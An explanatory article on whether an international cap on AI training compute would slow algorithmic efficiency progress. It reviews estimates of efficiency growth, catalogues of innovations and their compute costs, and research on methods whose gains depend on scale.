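# Whether an international compute cap would itself slow algorithmic progress in AI

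## What a compute cap limits and how algorithmic progress is measured

An international compute cap is a proposed agreement under which states would limit the computing power that developers may use to train artificial intelligence. The idea appeals partly because computing power comes from specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, which inspectors can find and count. But researchers keep finding methods that get the same result with less computation, so a limit that rules out a dangerous system this year may permit it a few years later. A cap meant to hold capability steady would therefore have to fall over time. How fast it must fall depends on whether the cap also slows the research that finds better methods, and people who study the question disagree about whether it would.

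The language models behind today's chatbots contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guess. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes over trillions of tokens, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety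 Report 2026* (2026). The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI.

More compute pays for a bigger model and more training text, and both reduce error in a fairly regular way. The usual formula is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Raising N or D shrinks one of the two fractions, while E is the error that no amount of either removes. Better methods enter the same formula from the other side. Ho and colleagues multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a 2023 model performs as if it had more parameters and more text than a 2013 model of the same size.

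"Methods" here includes new architectures (the basic design of the network), better training procedures, and cleaner or better-chosen text. The field calls improvements in all of these algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 guide by Anson Ho, suggests that most of the recent improvement may come from data.

Researchers measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and the new method takes 5 × 10²³, the gain is 2. A developer who still uses 10²⁴ FLOP then gets a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method, and researchers say the developer has 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of "effective compute". Gains multiply as long as the improvements don't overlap, so gains of 2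 and 1.5 combine to a gain of 3.

Most algorithmic gains are modest. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind nearly all current language models, gave a multiplier of about 7, with a confidence interval from 3 to 46.

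### Why a fixed cap weakens

Suppose that states set a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP because they believe a dangerous system would need slightly more than that. Call the yearly improvement in efficiency g. After t years the same system needs only 1/gᵗ as much compute, and the cap has to follow it down:

cap after t years = starting cap / gᵗ

The decline rate, the factor by which the cap has to fall each year, equals g. If g is 3, the cap must drop to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two.

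The formula requires g, the rate of progress, under the cap, which nobody has observed. Every historical estimate comes from years in which developers used several times more compute than the year before. If efficiency research would continue at the same pace under a cap, the historical rate is the right one to use. If the research depends on compute, g is endogenous, meaning that the cap changes it. A cap that lowered g from 3 to 1.5 would need to fall by a third in its first year instead of two thirds.

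Lowering the cap also gets harder the lower it goes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two separate problems. The legal threshold for training must come down as efficiency improves, and the compute needed for a dangerous system shrinks toward what small, unmonitored groups of chips can supply. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, Barnett writes, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Berkeley group that has drafted an agreement built on training thresholds.) A slower decline in the compute needed would therefore delay the point at which enforcement stops working.

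### How fast efficiency has improved

The historical reference point is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They fitted the formula above, with its added terms for time, to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had known scores on standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation with updated data that has the same central estimate but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 64.

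Extended from 2014 to 2023, the central rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn against relying on that number, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to it. They also note that new methods and increases in training compute tended to arrive together, which makes it hard to estimate how much each contributed. This matters for a cap because their data can't show how methods would have developed if training compute had stayed constant.

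Most newer estimates are higher. Barnett gives the range in the literature as 3× to 60× a year. The 60× estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's newest figure is in its February 2026 guide, where Ho's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Ho adds that his guess might change from day to day.

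The gap between 3× and 60× a year matters a great deal to a treaty drafter, because after two years it means dividing the cap by 3,600 rather than by 9. Part of the gap exists because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, and much of the recent improvement has come from there. The study also scores models on predicting text, while the newer work uses exam-like benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on those benchmarks without improving it as much at other tasks, which would inflate the measured rate.

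The choice of method affects the estimate at least as much. The simplest method picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through the points. There are usually only a few points, so two models released close together can skew the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Using the same data, MIRI gets 60× a year from a weighted average of its lines and 16× from their median.

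More elaborate statistical models avoid the worst of this but add their own assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6× a year with its main approach and 10× and 20× with two alternatives, according to Epoch AI's tabulation. Ho, a co-author, concedes a more serious problem. The main approach assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

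Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like a gain in efficiency. Distillation doesn't help a developer go beyond what the larger model could already do. So if a cap were set at the level of today's biggest runs, developers would have no larger model from which to distill more advanced abilities, and part of the measured rate of algorithmic progress ought to disappear. A cap set well below existing models would not have this effect, because the larger models would already exist.

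Despite these problems, the estimates are probably informative within wide limits. The evidence supports a rate of several-fold a year much better than it supports any particular figure. Different approaches agree on that rough rate, and individual comparisons are consistent with it. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from that comparison.

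The price of running a finished model is a different measure that often gets confused with these. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

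But prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers compete. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove those effects. They looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them, and then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. Prices for the best-value models had dropped 5× to 10× a year in total. After the adjustments, a drop of about 3× a year remained, which they attributed to better methods.

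Even that remainder does not measure how fast training efficiency improves, because developers can cut running costs by training a smaller model for much longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts the cost of each run roughly tenfold. Some of the fall in prices thus comes from using more training compute, which a training cap would forbid, so a 13-fold fall in running costs does not mean that the cap has to fall 13-fold.

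### What each kind of cap restricts

A per-run cap limits the compute of any single training run. It is the central rule in the regime that Barnett analyses, which also includes controls on large groups of chips and on some research. On its own, the cap rules out only the largest experiments. Josephson points out that leading laboratories now regard an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, as small. Running a hundred H100s for a week, at perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, uses about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1/400 of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. A developer with 100,000 of these chips, about a fifteenth of the capacity of the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, could run around 50,000 such experiments a year without breaking the rule. It might well run more of them than before, since chips no longer used to train giant models would be free for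 other work.

A cap on total operations over a period limits the sum of all the computation it counts. With an allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, the same developer could run about 4,000 of those week-long experiments if it did nothing else. Experiments would then compete with the training of products and, if the rules count it, with running those products for customers. The effect on research would depend on what the developer chose to cut.

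A hardware cap, which limits the AI chips an actor may own or use without supervision, works in a similar way, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so many operations in a year. It limits every use of the chips, including experiments. The unit matters because performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year, so a cap set in dollars would loosen steadily, while one set in FLOP/s would not. If the cap covers only unsupervised chips, its effect on research depends on what supervisors allow on the supervised ones.

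Only a research-compute cap specifically targets experiments, by limiting the total amount or share of compute that a developer may spend on improving AI. Inspectors would have to tell an experiment from an ordinary small training run on the same chips, which could be difficult.

Each of these caps matters only if it is binding, meaning that developers would use more compute if the rules let them. Whether a binding cap would lower g depends on what efficiency research needs, and the dispute is over four inputs.

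- **Large experiments.** Many ideas that look good in a small model disappoint in a big one, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and whom Epoch AI quotes. If developers can only find out by testing at scale, even a per-run cap would slow them down.
- **Growth in compute.** Some gains get larger as training runs do, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to a few inventions of that sort. Efficiency could then stall along with compute, however hard researchers worked.
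- **Research labour.** This includes the work of AI systems as well as people. AI systems need chips to run, so a hardware cap could cut their work directly, whereas a per-run cap would leave them free to carry on with whatever models already exist.
- **Open publication.** When one laboratory publishes a method, the others are spared the experiments it took to find it, and the transformer itself spread that way. Secrecy, whether companies or governments impose it, would make each developer repeat more of the work.

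## The view that efficiency research would continue on small computers

On this view, researchers find better methods through many small experiments, so a cap on large training runs would not affect most of their work. An early version of the argument appears in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about a study of image-recognition models. One commenter accepts that algorithmic progress uses plenty of compute, but "in many small runs, not big runs", and guesses that a permanent halt to runs above current size would at most double the time until advanced AI arrives. Another replies that better methods come from using compute for trial and error, so progress would stagnate once compute did. The two are partly talking about different rules, since the first commenter considers a halt to only the largest runs, under which chips would still get cheaper, while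 the second assumes that compute as a whole stops growing.

Neither commenter had figures for how much compute past inventions took to develop. Barnett (2025) collected some in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, and they are the best evidence for the view.

### What past innovations used

Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett used the technical reports for those models and three predecessors to identify which methods the developers had adopted, and included methods on that basis regardless of how often other researchers had cited the papers.

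For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations used to train all the researchers' models and the combined speed of their chips. The team that introduced the transformer, for example, trained all its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could repeat that training in 28 hours.

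Barnett then worked out how many of the 36 would have fitted under a cap. Limiting total operations to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s, the number in one ordinary server. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone, like American export controls on chips, are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He recommends combining caps with other measures rather than giving up on them. In *The Closing Window*, a year later, he writes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably take some restrictions on research too.

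Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these rearrange a calculation so that it runs faster or takes less memory while giving mathematically identical results. They can be tested in a few steps on the right hardware, because nobody has to train a whole model to check whether quality suffers. But the hardware needed can be large. ZeRO, which divides the data that training keeps in memory among many chips, took almost no operations, but its developers used chips with the combined speed of about 50 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would therefore have stopped ZeRO, even though a cap on operations would have allowed it.

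Developers under a hardware cap may not need many of the innovations it would rule out. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 innovations, and nine of those figures clearly exceeded eight H100s. Most of these nine innovations are ways to spread training across a large cluster, which a developer with one server wouldn't need.

For a cap on operations, the exact level makes surprisingly little difference to the overall count, because the innovations vary so much in cost. Leaving out the negligible ones, the cheapest took 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the most expensive nearly 4 × 10²³. The date of an innovation matters more, as a count from Barnett's catalogue shows:

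| Cap on total operations | Innovations from 2014–2023 that fit (of 28) | Innovations from 2024 that fit (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 23 | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 26 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 | 8 |

Raising the cap a hundredfold, from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP, would allow only 11 more of the 36 innovations. But a cap of 10²² FLOP, which would have allowed most of the older innovations, would have excluded seven of the eight from 2024.

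### Rising requirements

Among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, that number grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (interval 1.44 to 2.76). Performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year over the same period, by the figure Barnett used, so cheaper chips can't account for all of the increase.

If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The median total computation, again leaving out the negligible cases, would be 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a month's work for that many chips. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have excluded nothing in the catalogue, but by 2028 it would exclude about half of the new innovations that need substantial computation. Barnett therefore accepts that caps at these levels might slow progress. Such caps would still be fairly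 low, since developers of the leading models of 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much.

A cap that falls every year would drop below this rising requirement sooner than a fixed cap. Suppose each developer had a total allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and regulators cut it to a third each year. By 2028 the allowance would be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, too little for the median project in Barnett's projection.

The projection is uncertain, however. Four years of growth would multiply operations by 12 at the bottom of the confidence interval and by 130 at the top. The recent entries may also exaggerate the trend. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and seven of the eight innovations from 2024 come from the companies that built the two models. A method that needs little compute and was published by a university group in 2024 may not have reached a leading model yet.

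More fundamentally, the trend describes what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett finds that teams with faster hardware also ran more operations, as one would expect if people use all the computing power they have. Outside the leading companies, the typical project has stayed small. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers about large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, and in every year most projects used between one and eight. Much of this published research would fit under an eight-chip cap. But only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, and those used significantly more chips than the rest.

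*Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, also offers some support. Respondents worried more about finding talent and data than about access to compute, with few differences between universities and industry. But people tend to choose projects that suit the machines they have, so we may learn little from their answers about what they would do with fewer machines.

### How scarcity could redirect research

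Barnett expects that under a cap researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also change what they look for, for example by shifting toward innovations that take little compute to develop and work best in models that take little compute to train.

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way shortages and rewards influence what inventors work on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They accept that past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but suggest that the field may have developed such methods because it was scaling up. A laboratory that expects several times more compute next year has little reason to perfect methods for small runs. Researchers who were short of compute would have no incentive to look for methods that help only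 in enormous models, and couldn't test them. Under a lasting constraint, they might learn to make ever better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which shares an author with the image-recognition study, argues that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when researchers scale them down, and that few people have had a reason to fix this. If so, the historical record makes compute look like more of a bottleneck than it is.

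If this argument is right, a cap could partly undermine itself by giving researchers a reason to work on methods that get more out of small runs. Those methods would bring the compute needed to build a dangerous system below the threshold.

Some efficiency gains do appear in small models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained language models at two small sizes using nanoGPT, a compact open-source training program. They compared scale-independent methods, which help about equally at every size, with methods that mainly benefit large models. The scale-independent methods together gave a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5, while the others made the smaller models worse. The paper concludes that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't prevent all of it. A gain of 3.5 equals about 14 months of progress at the historical rate of 3× a year. The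 experiment doesn't show how many more scale-independent methods remain to be found, or how quickly researchers would find them.

Evidence that scarcity changes what people study is weaker. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, China's research output rose relative to America's in several areas that save compute, including compressing models, fine-tuning them (adjusting a finished model for a new task) with less compute, and running them on small devices. This is a correlation, and it rests on numbers of papers rather than shares, so part of the rise may reflect the general growth of Chinese AI publishing. Most of this research also reduces the compute needed to adapt or run an existing model, which does little to reduce the compute needed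 to train a more capable one from scratch.

Universities offer a similar example. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that as companies pulled ahead in compute, purely academic teams became rarer in the topics that need the most compute. Academics turned instead to open models that companies had already trained, so scarcity redirected their research largely away from pre-training.

Companies with less compute have focused more on efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that a shortage pushes them to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, whereas a laboratory with more compute loses much more when an experiment fails in a giant training run. One result is DeepSeek's more efficient version of attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. But many of the most notable innovations came from OpenAI and Google, which had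 plenty of compute, and Epoch AI doubts that companies with less of it innovate faster.

These groups worked under different conditions from those a treaty would create. Each could copy discoveries from someone with more compute, and each risked seeing its small-scale methods overtaken by a competitor's larger model. Under an international cap, researchers would have fewer discoveries to copy but a stronger reason to make small runs work, because larger models would no longer threaten to overtake them. It is hard to know which effect would be larger.

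### What Barnett's count leaves out

Several omissions make innovation look as if it needed less compute than it did, which makes caps look less restrictive than they would be. Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported, and they seldom report failures. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the published number of GPUs with the number the researchers said they had used. The researchers had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some explained that they had left experiments out. The unreported part could be much larger at companies. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can copy ideas from richer rivals.

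Counting the compute used in failed experiments would not by itself overturn the overall result. If those experiments meant that every innovation really took ten times the reported operations, a cap of 10²² FLOP would still have allowed 18 of the 36, down from 24. The same correction would reduce the number of 2024 innovations that fit under a cap of 10²³ FLOP from three to one.

Developers also have to confirm that a method works in large models before they rely on it, and many of the original papers don't do this. The catalogue includes one such check, in which DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to validate fill-in-the-middle, a way of teaching a model to complete a gap in a text. That was about a third more than the original research took. Barnett also did not add the compute behind the earlier work on which each innovation builds. A way of extending rotary position embeddings, which tell a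 model where each token is in a text, took about 100 times as many operations as the original embeddings. Counting the whole line of research would give a higher figure for the later method.

Barnett's data also leave out closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These laboratories work at the largest scales, and their unpublished discoveries may have taken more compute than those in open models. Companies may also prefer not to disclose their hardware. Barnett has no hardware figure for any innovation from 2024, so the estimate for eight H100s relies entirely on older work, which generally used less compute.

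Other features of the method make caps look more restrictive than they would be. A team with fewer chips could run them for longer. Eight H100s running for a year would perform about 10²³ operations, enough for 29 of the 36 innovations if the number of operations were the only constraint. Researchers could also have reached many of the same conclusions with fewer or smaller experiments. Because Barnett adds up the compute from all the runs behind a paper, a per-run cap would exclude fewer innovations than the count implies.

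Leaving out post-training could bias the result in either direction. When Barnett wrote, post-training generally took much less compute than pre-training, so its innovations may have taken less compute to develop and been easier to fit under a cap. But developers have been using more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success, and experiments on it may come to need more compute too.

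The share of innovations that fit under a cap does not show how quickly researchers would make them. Barnett's example of a cap on operations is a budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month. A team with that budget could repeat all the transformer experiments 25 times a month, but failed ideas would use up the same budget. Work that needs 10²³ FLOP would take more than eight years. The budget would apply to each team separately, so the overall pace would depend partly on how many teams there were.

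Even if the count of one half is right, the slowdown might not be small. Suppose that all 36 innovations were equally valuable and a cap removed half of them. Because gains multiply, a rate of progress of 3× a year would fall to the square root of 3, or about 1.7×. To offset this progress, the cap would then have to fall by 42% a year instead of 67%.

However, most of the gain that researchers have traced to particular methods comes from two innovations, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling rule, according to Epoch AI's guide. The Chinchilla research showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. The transformer fits under every cap in the table above, but the Chinchilla research, at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, fits only under the loosest. Better data may matter more than either innovation, yet only four of Barnett's 36 entries concern data or the way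 software divides text into tokens.

An innovation that took little compute to develop may still not be worth much under a cap. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times, but they class it among the methods that need large amounts of compute to show their full benefit. If most progress has been of that kind, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, a cap could slow progress substantially even if all small experiments continued.

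## The view that efficiency gains depend on growing compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, provides the main evidence that efficiency gains depend on growing compute. It estimates how the advantage of newer methods over older ones changes with the size of the training run.

### How a method's advantage can grow

A compute-equivalent gain is usually a single number, such as 2. Gundlach's team replaced the number with a function, f(C). If the old method uses C FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). For a scale-independent method, f(C) is constant. A scale-dependent method might save half the compute in a small model and 99% in a large one.

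The difference comes from how quickly each method improves as compute rises. Suppose that the removable part of a model's loss, the part above the fixed error E, falls in proportion to 1/Cᵃ with the old method and 1/Cᵇ with the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute saved gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If the exponents a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the new method's advantage is a fixed multiple. If b is larger, the advantage keeps growing with compute.

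The main example is the transformer's lead over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so halving the removable loss takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times more with a transformer. By the formula above, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's lead.

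### What the experiments found

Gundlach's team started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older or different version, and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss. Moving the step that keeps signals inside the network in a stable range gave the largest gain, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better rule for updating the parameters gave a factor of 1.67, rotary position embeddings gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the updates made less than 5% difference.

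These gains did not multiply as the usual theory assumes. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the switch from the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold gain for a modern transformer over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Tests that change one component at a time would therefore exaggerate what each component contributed.

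To see how the gains change with scale, the team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. Extending the fitted lines to the compute that developers used in 2017 suggests that the LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much. Sanderson and colleagues derived their lower estimate of 20 to 50 times from the original transformer paper, in which a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP matched an earlier model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at translating English into French.

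The later improvements to the transformer, by contrast, appear to be scale-independent, because a version with the four older components improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one.

The second scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. The Chinchilla researchers found in 2022 that model and text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go to a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models tested. Gundlach's team calculated, rather than measured, how much compute a developer following Kaplan would waste, assuming the Chinchilla rule is correct. The two recommendations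 almost agree in the range Kaplan studied and diverge beyond it, so the waste grows with scale even without the kind of change in exponent found between the LSTM and the transformer. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models.

Adding these results together gives an estimate of total progress. The paper has two versions, which stop at different years and give different totals:

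| Version | Compute level | LSTM to transformer | Chinchilla rule | Total gain | Share of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2025) | 2025, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 846× | nearly 10× | 21,400× | 91% |
| Revised (2026) | 2023, about 10²² FLOP | 352× | 3.7× | 3,360× | 88% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The experimental figures above come from the revised version. Its total of 3,360 is about a sixth of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated, so a fair amount of the measured progress remains unexplained. The compute levels follow the trend among notable models, but the largest runs have used several hundred times more compute than the 2025 figure.

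### Progress at constant compute

Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the first version of the MIT results in its 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* to separate the effect of better methods from that of growing compute, which Ho and colleagues couldn't do. With training runs growing as they did, the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold, a doubling about every 7 months. With every run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore grows about 3.5× a year in the first case and 1.9× in the second, so a cap meant to hold capability steady would have had to fall by roughly 71% or 47% a year, respectively. Forethought infers that a per-run cap would need less support from restrictions on research than advocates of such a cap have assumed.

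Even the slower rate mostly reflects the switch to the transformer, which accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain. Without it, the doubling time is far longer. In the revised MIT paper, everything between 2017 and 2023 other than the transformer and the Chinchilla rule adds up to a roughly 2.6-fold gain, or 17% a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer with well-chosen settings, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. But Byrnes relies heavily on the MIT paper and disclaims any expertise, so his estimate is only a weak check on the paper's.

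A cap that followed this history would have fallen unevenly, and nobody could have put its largest cut into a schedule agreed in advance. Regulators who had capped LSTM training at 2017 levels would have had to cut the cap to about 1/77 of that level when the transformer arrived, then make much smaller cuts in the following years.

The historical rate also depends on what researchers compare new models with. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a laboratory that adopts one good transformer design and then only makes it bigger each year. The laboratory appears to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but it makes no progress relative to an ordinary transformer. A developer under a cap set today would start from the transformer, so only improvements on the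 transformer would help it build a dangerous system within the cap. This is a good reason to think that the historical rate overstates how fast a new cap would have to fall.

Two big changes in a decade are a small sample, however. Readers drew opposite lessons from them in the comments on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of its paper. One thought that software progress would be slow without more compute. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the gains, nobody knows what a third would do. Forethought also thinks the evidence could support either conclusion. If different methods become useful at different amounts of compute, and compute stops growing at a high level, there may be many methods left to find at that level. A cap near today's largest runs would stop growth at a scale that few researchers have had time to explore.

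### Mixture-of-experts models

The MIT estimates may understate the share of progress that depends on scale, because they treat the gain from one important method, mixture-of-experts, as the same at every scale. An ordinary, or "dense", transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of the network into blocks called experts and routes each token to only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters for about the same computation per token. Gundlach's team did not test this design. They took a constant twofold gain from earlier studies and noted that newer versions might gain more at scale.

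The newer studies mostly find that efficiency gains depend on growing compute. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models rose as a power of training compute. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time. To check this, they trained one such model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about a related family of models, reports the same upward trend in runs between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

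*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates larger gains, 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since the paper's largest model had 3.7 billion parameters in total. Two studies from 2022 had instead concluded that the advantage shrinks or even disappears in larger models. Krajewski and colleagues say the results conflict because the earlier studies fixed the length of training and the size of each expert, which put large mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage.

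A commenter on the MIT FutureTech post makes a similar complaint about the studies that suggest a small gain. In the commenter's reading of one set of experiments, models that use one expert in eight show a threefold gain, and models that use one in 32 show a sixfold gain. But those models need three and six times as much text per active parameter, respectively, as a dense model. An experiment that trains both kinds of model with the dense model's ratio of text to active parameters would miss much of the benefit.

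The theory is less clear. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), under some conditions adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. The gain would then be roughly the same at every scale.

An efficiency gain that grows with compute can still substantially weaken a low cap. On Krajewski's estimates, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models only doubles when compute increases 100,000-fold. A developer limited to 10²⁰ FLOP would already have a 20-fold gain, and so would keep most of the method's benefit under the cap.

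### A direct test in small models

Sanderson and colleagues sorted seven well-known methods by whether their benefits depend on compute. The dependent group contains the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and two changes to attention. They estimated gains of about 1.7 each for two scale-independent methods, rotary embeddings and layer normalisation, and generally much larger gains for the dependent group.

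The paper's own experiments provide weaker support. One method tested, multi-query attention, saves memory by making attention's parallel "heads" share one record of earlier tokens instead of each storing its own. In a model of about 50 million parameters, it had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.673, so it needed about 50% more compute than the baseline. At 110 million parameters, the gain was 0.931. The gain from sparse attention, in which each token takes account of only some of the earlier ones, rose from 0.515 to 0.964. The paper interprets this rise as a sign of methods whose benefits appear at larger scale.

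But multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model faster, not to make training more efficient. In the original 2019 work, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a 12.1-fold speedup. The experiment by Josephson and other researchers didn't measure that benefit. A reply to Josephson on LessWrong makes this objection and adds that anyone could have predicted the saving at large scale from how the method uses memory.

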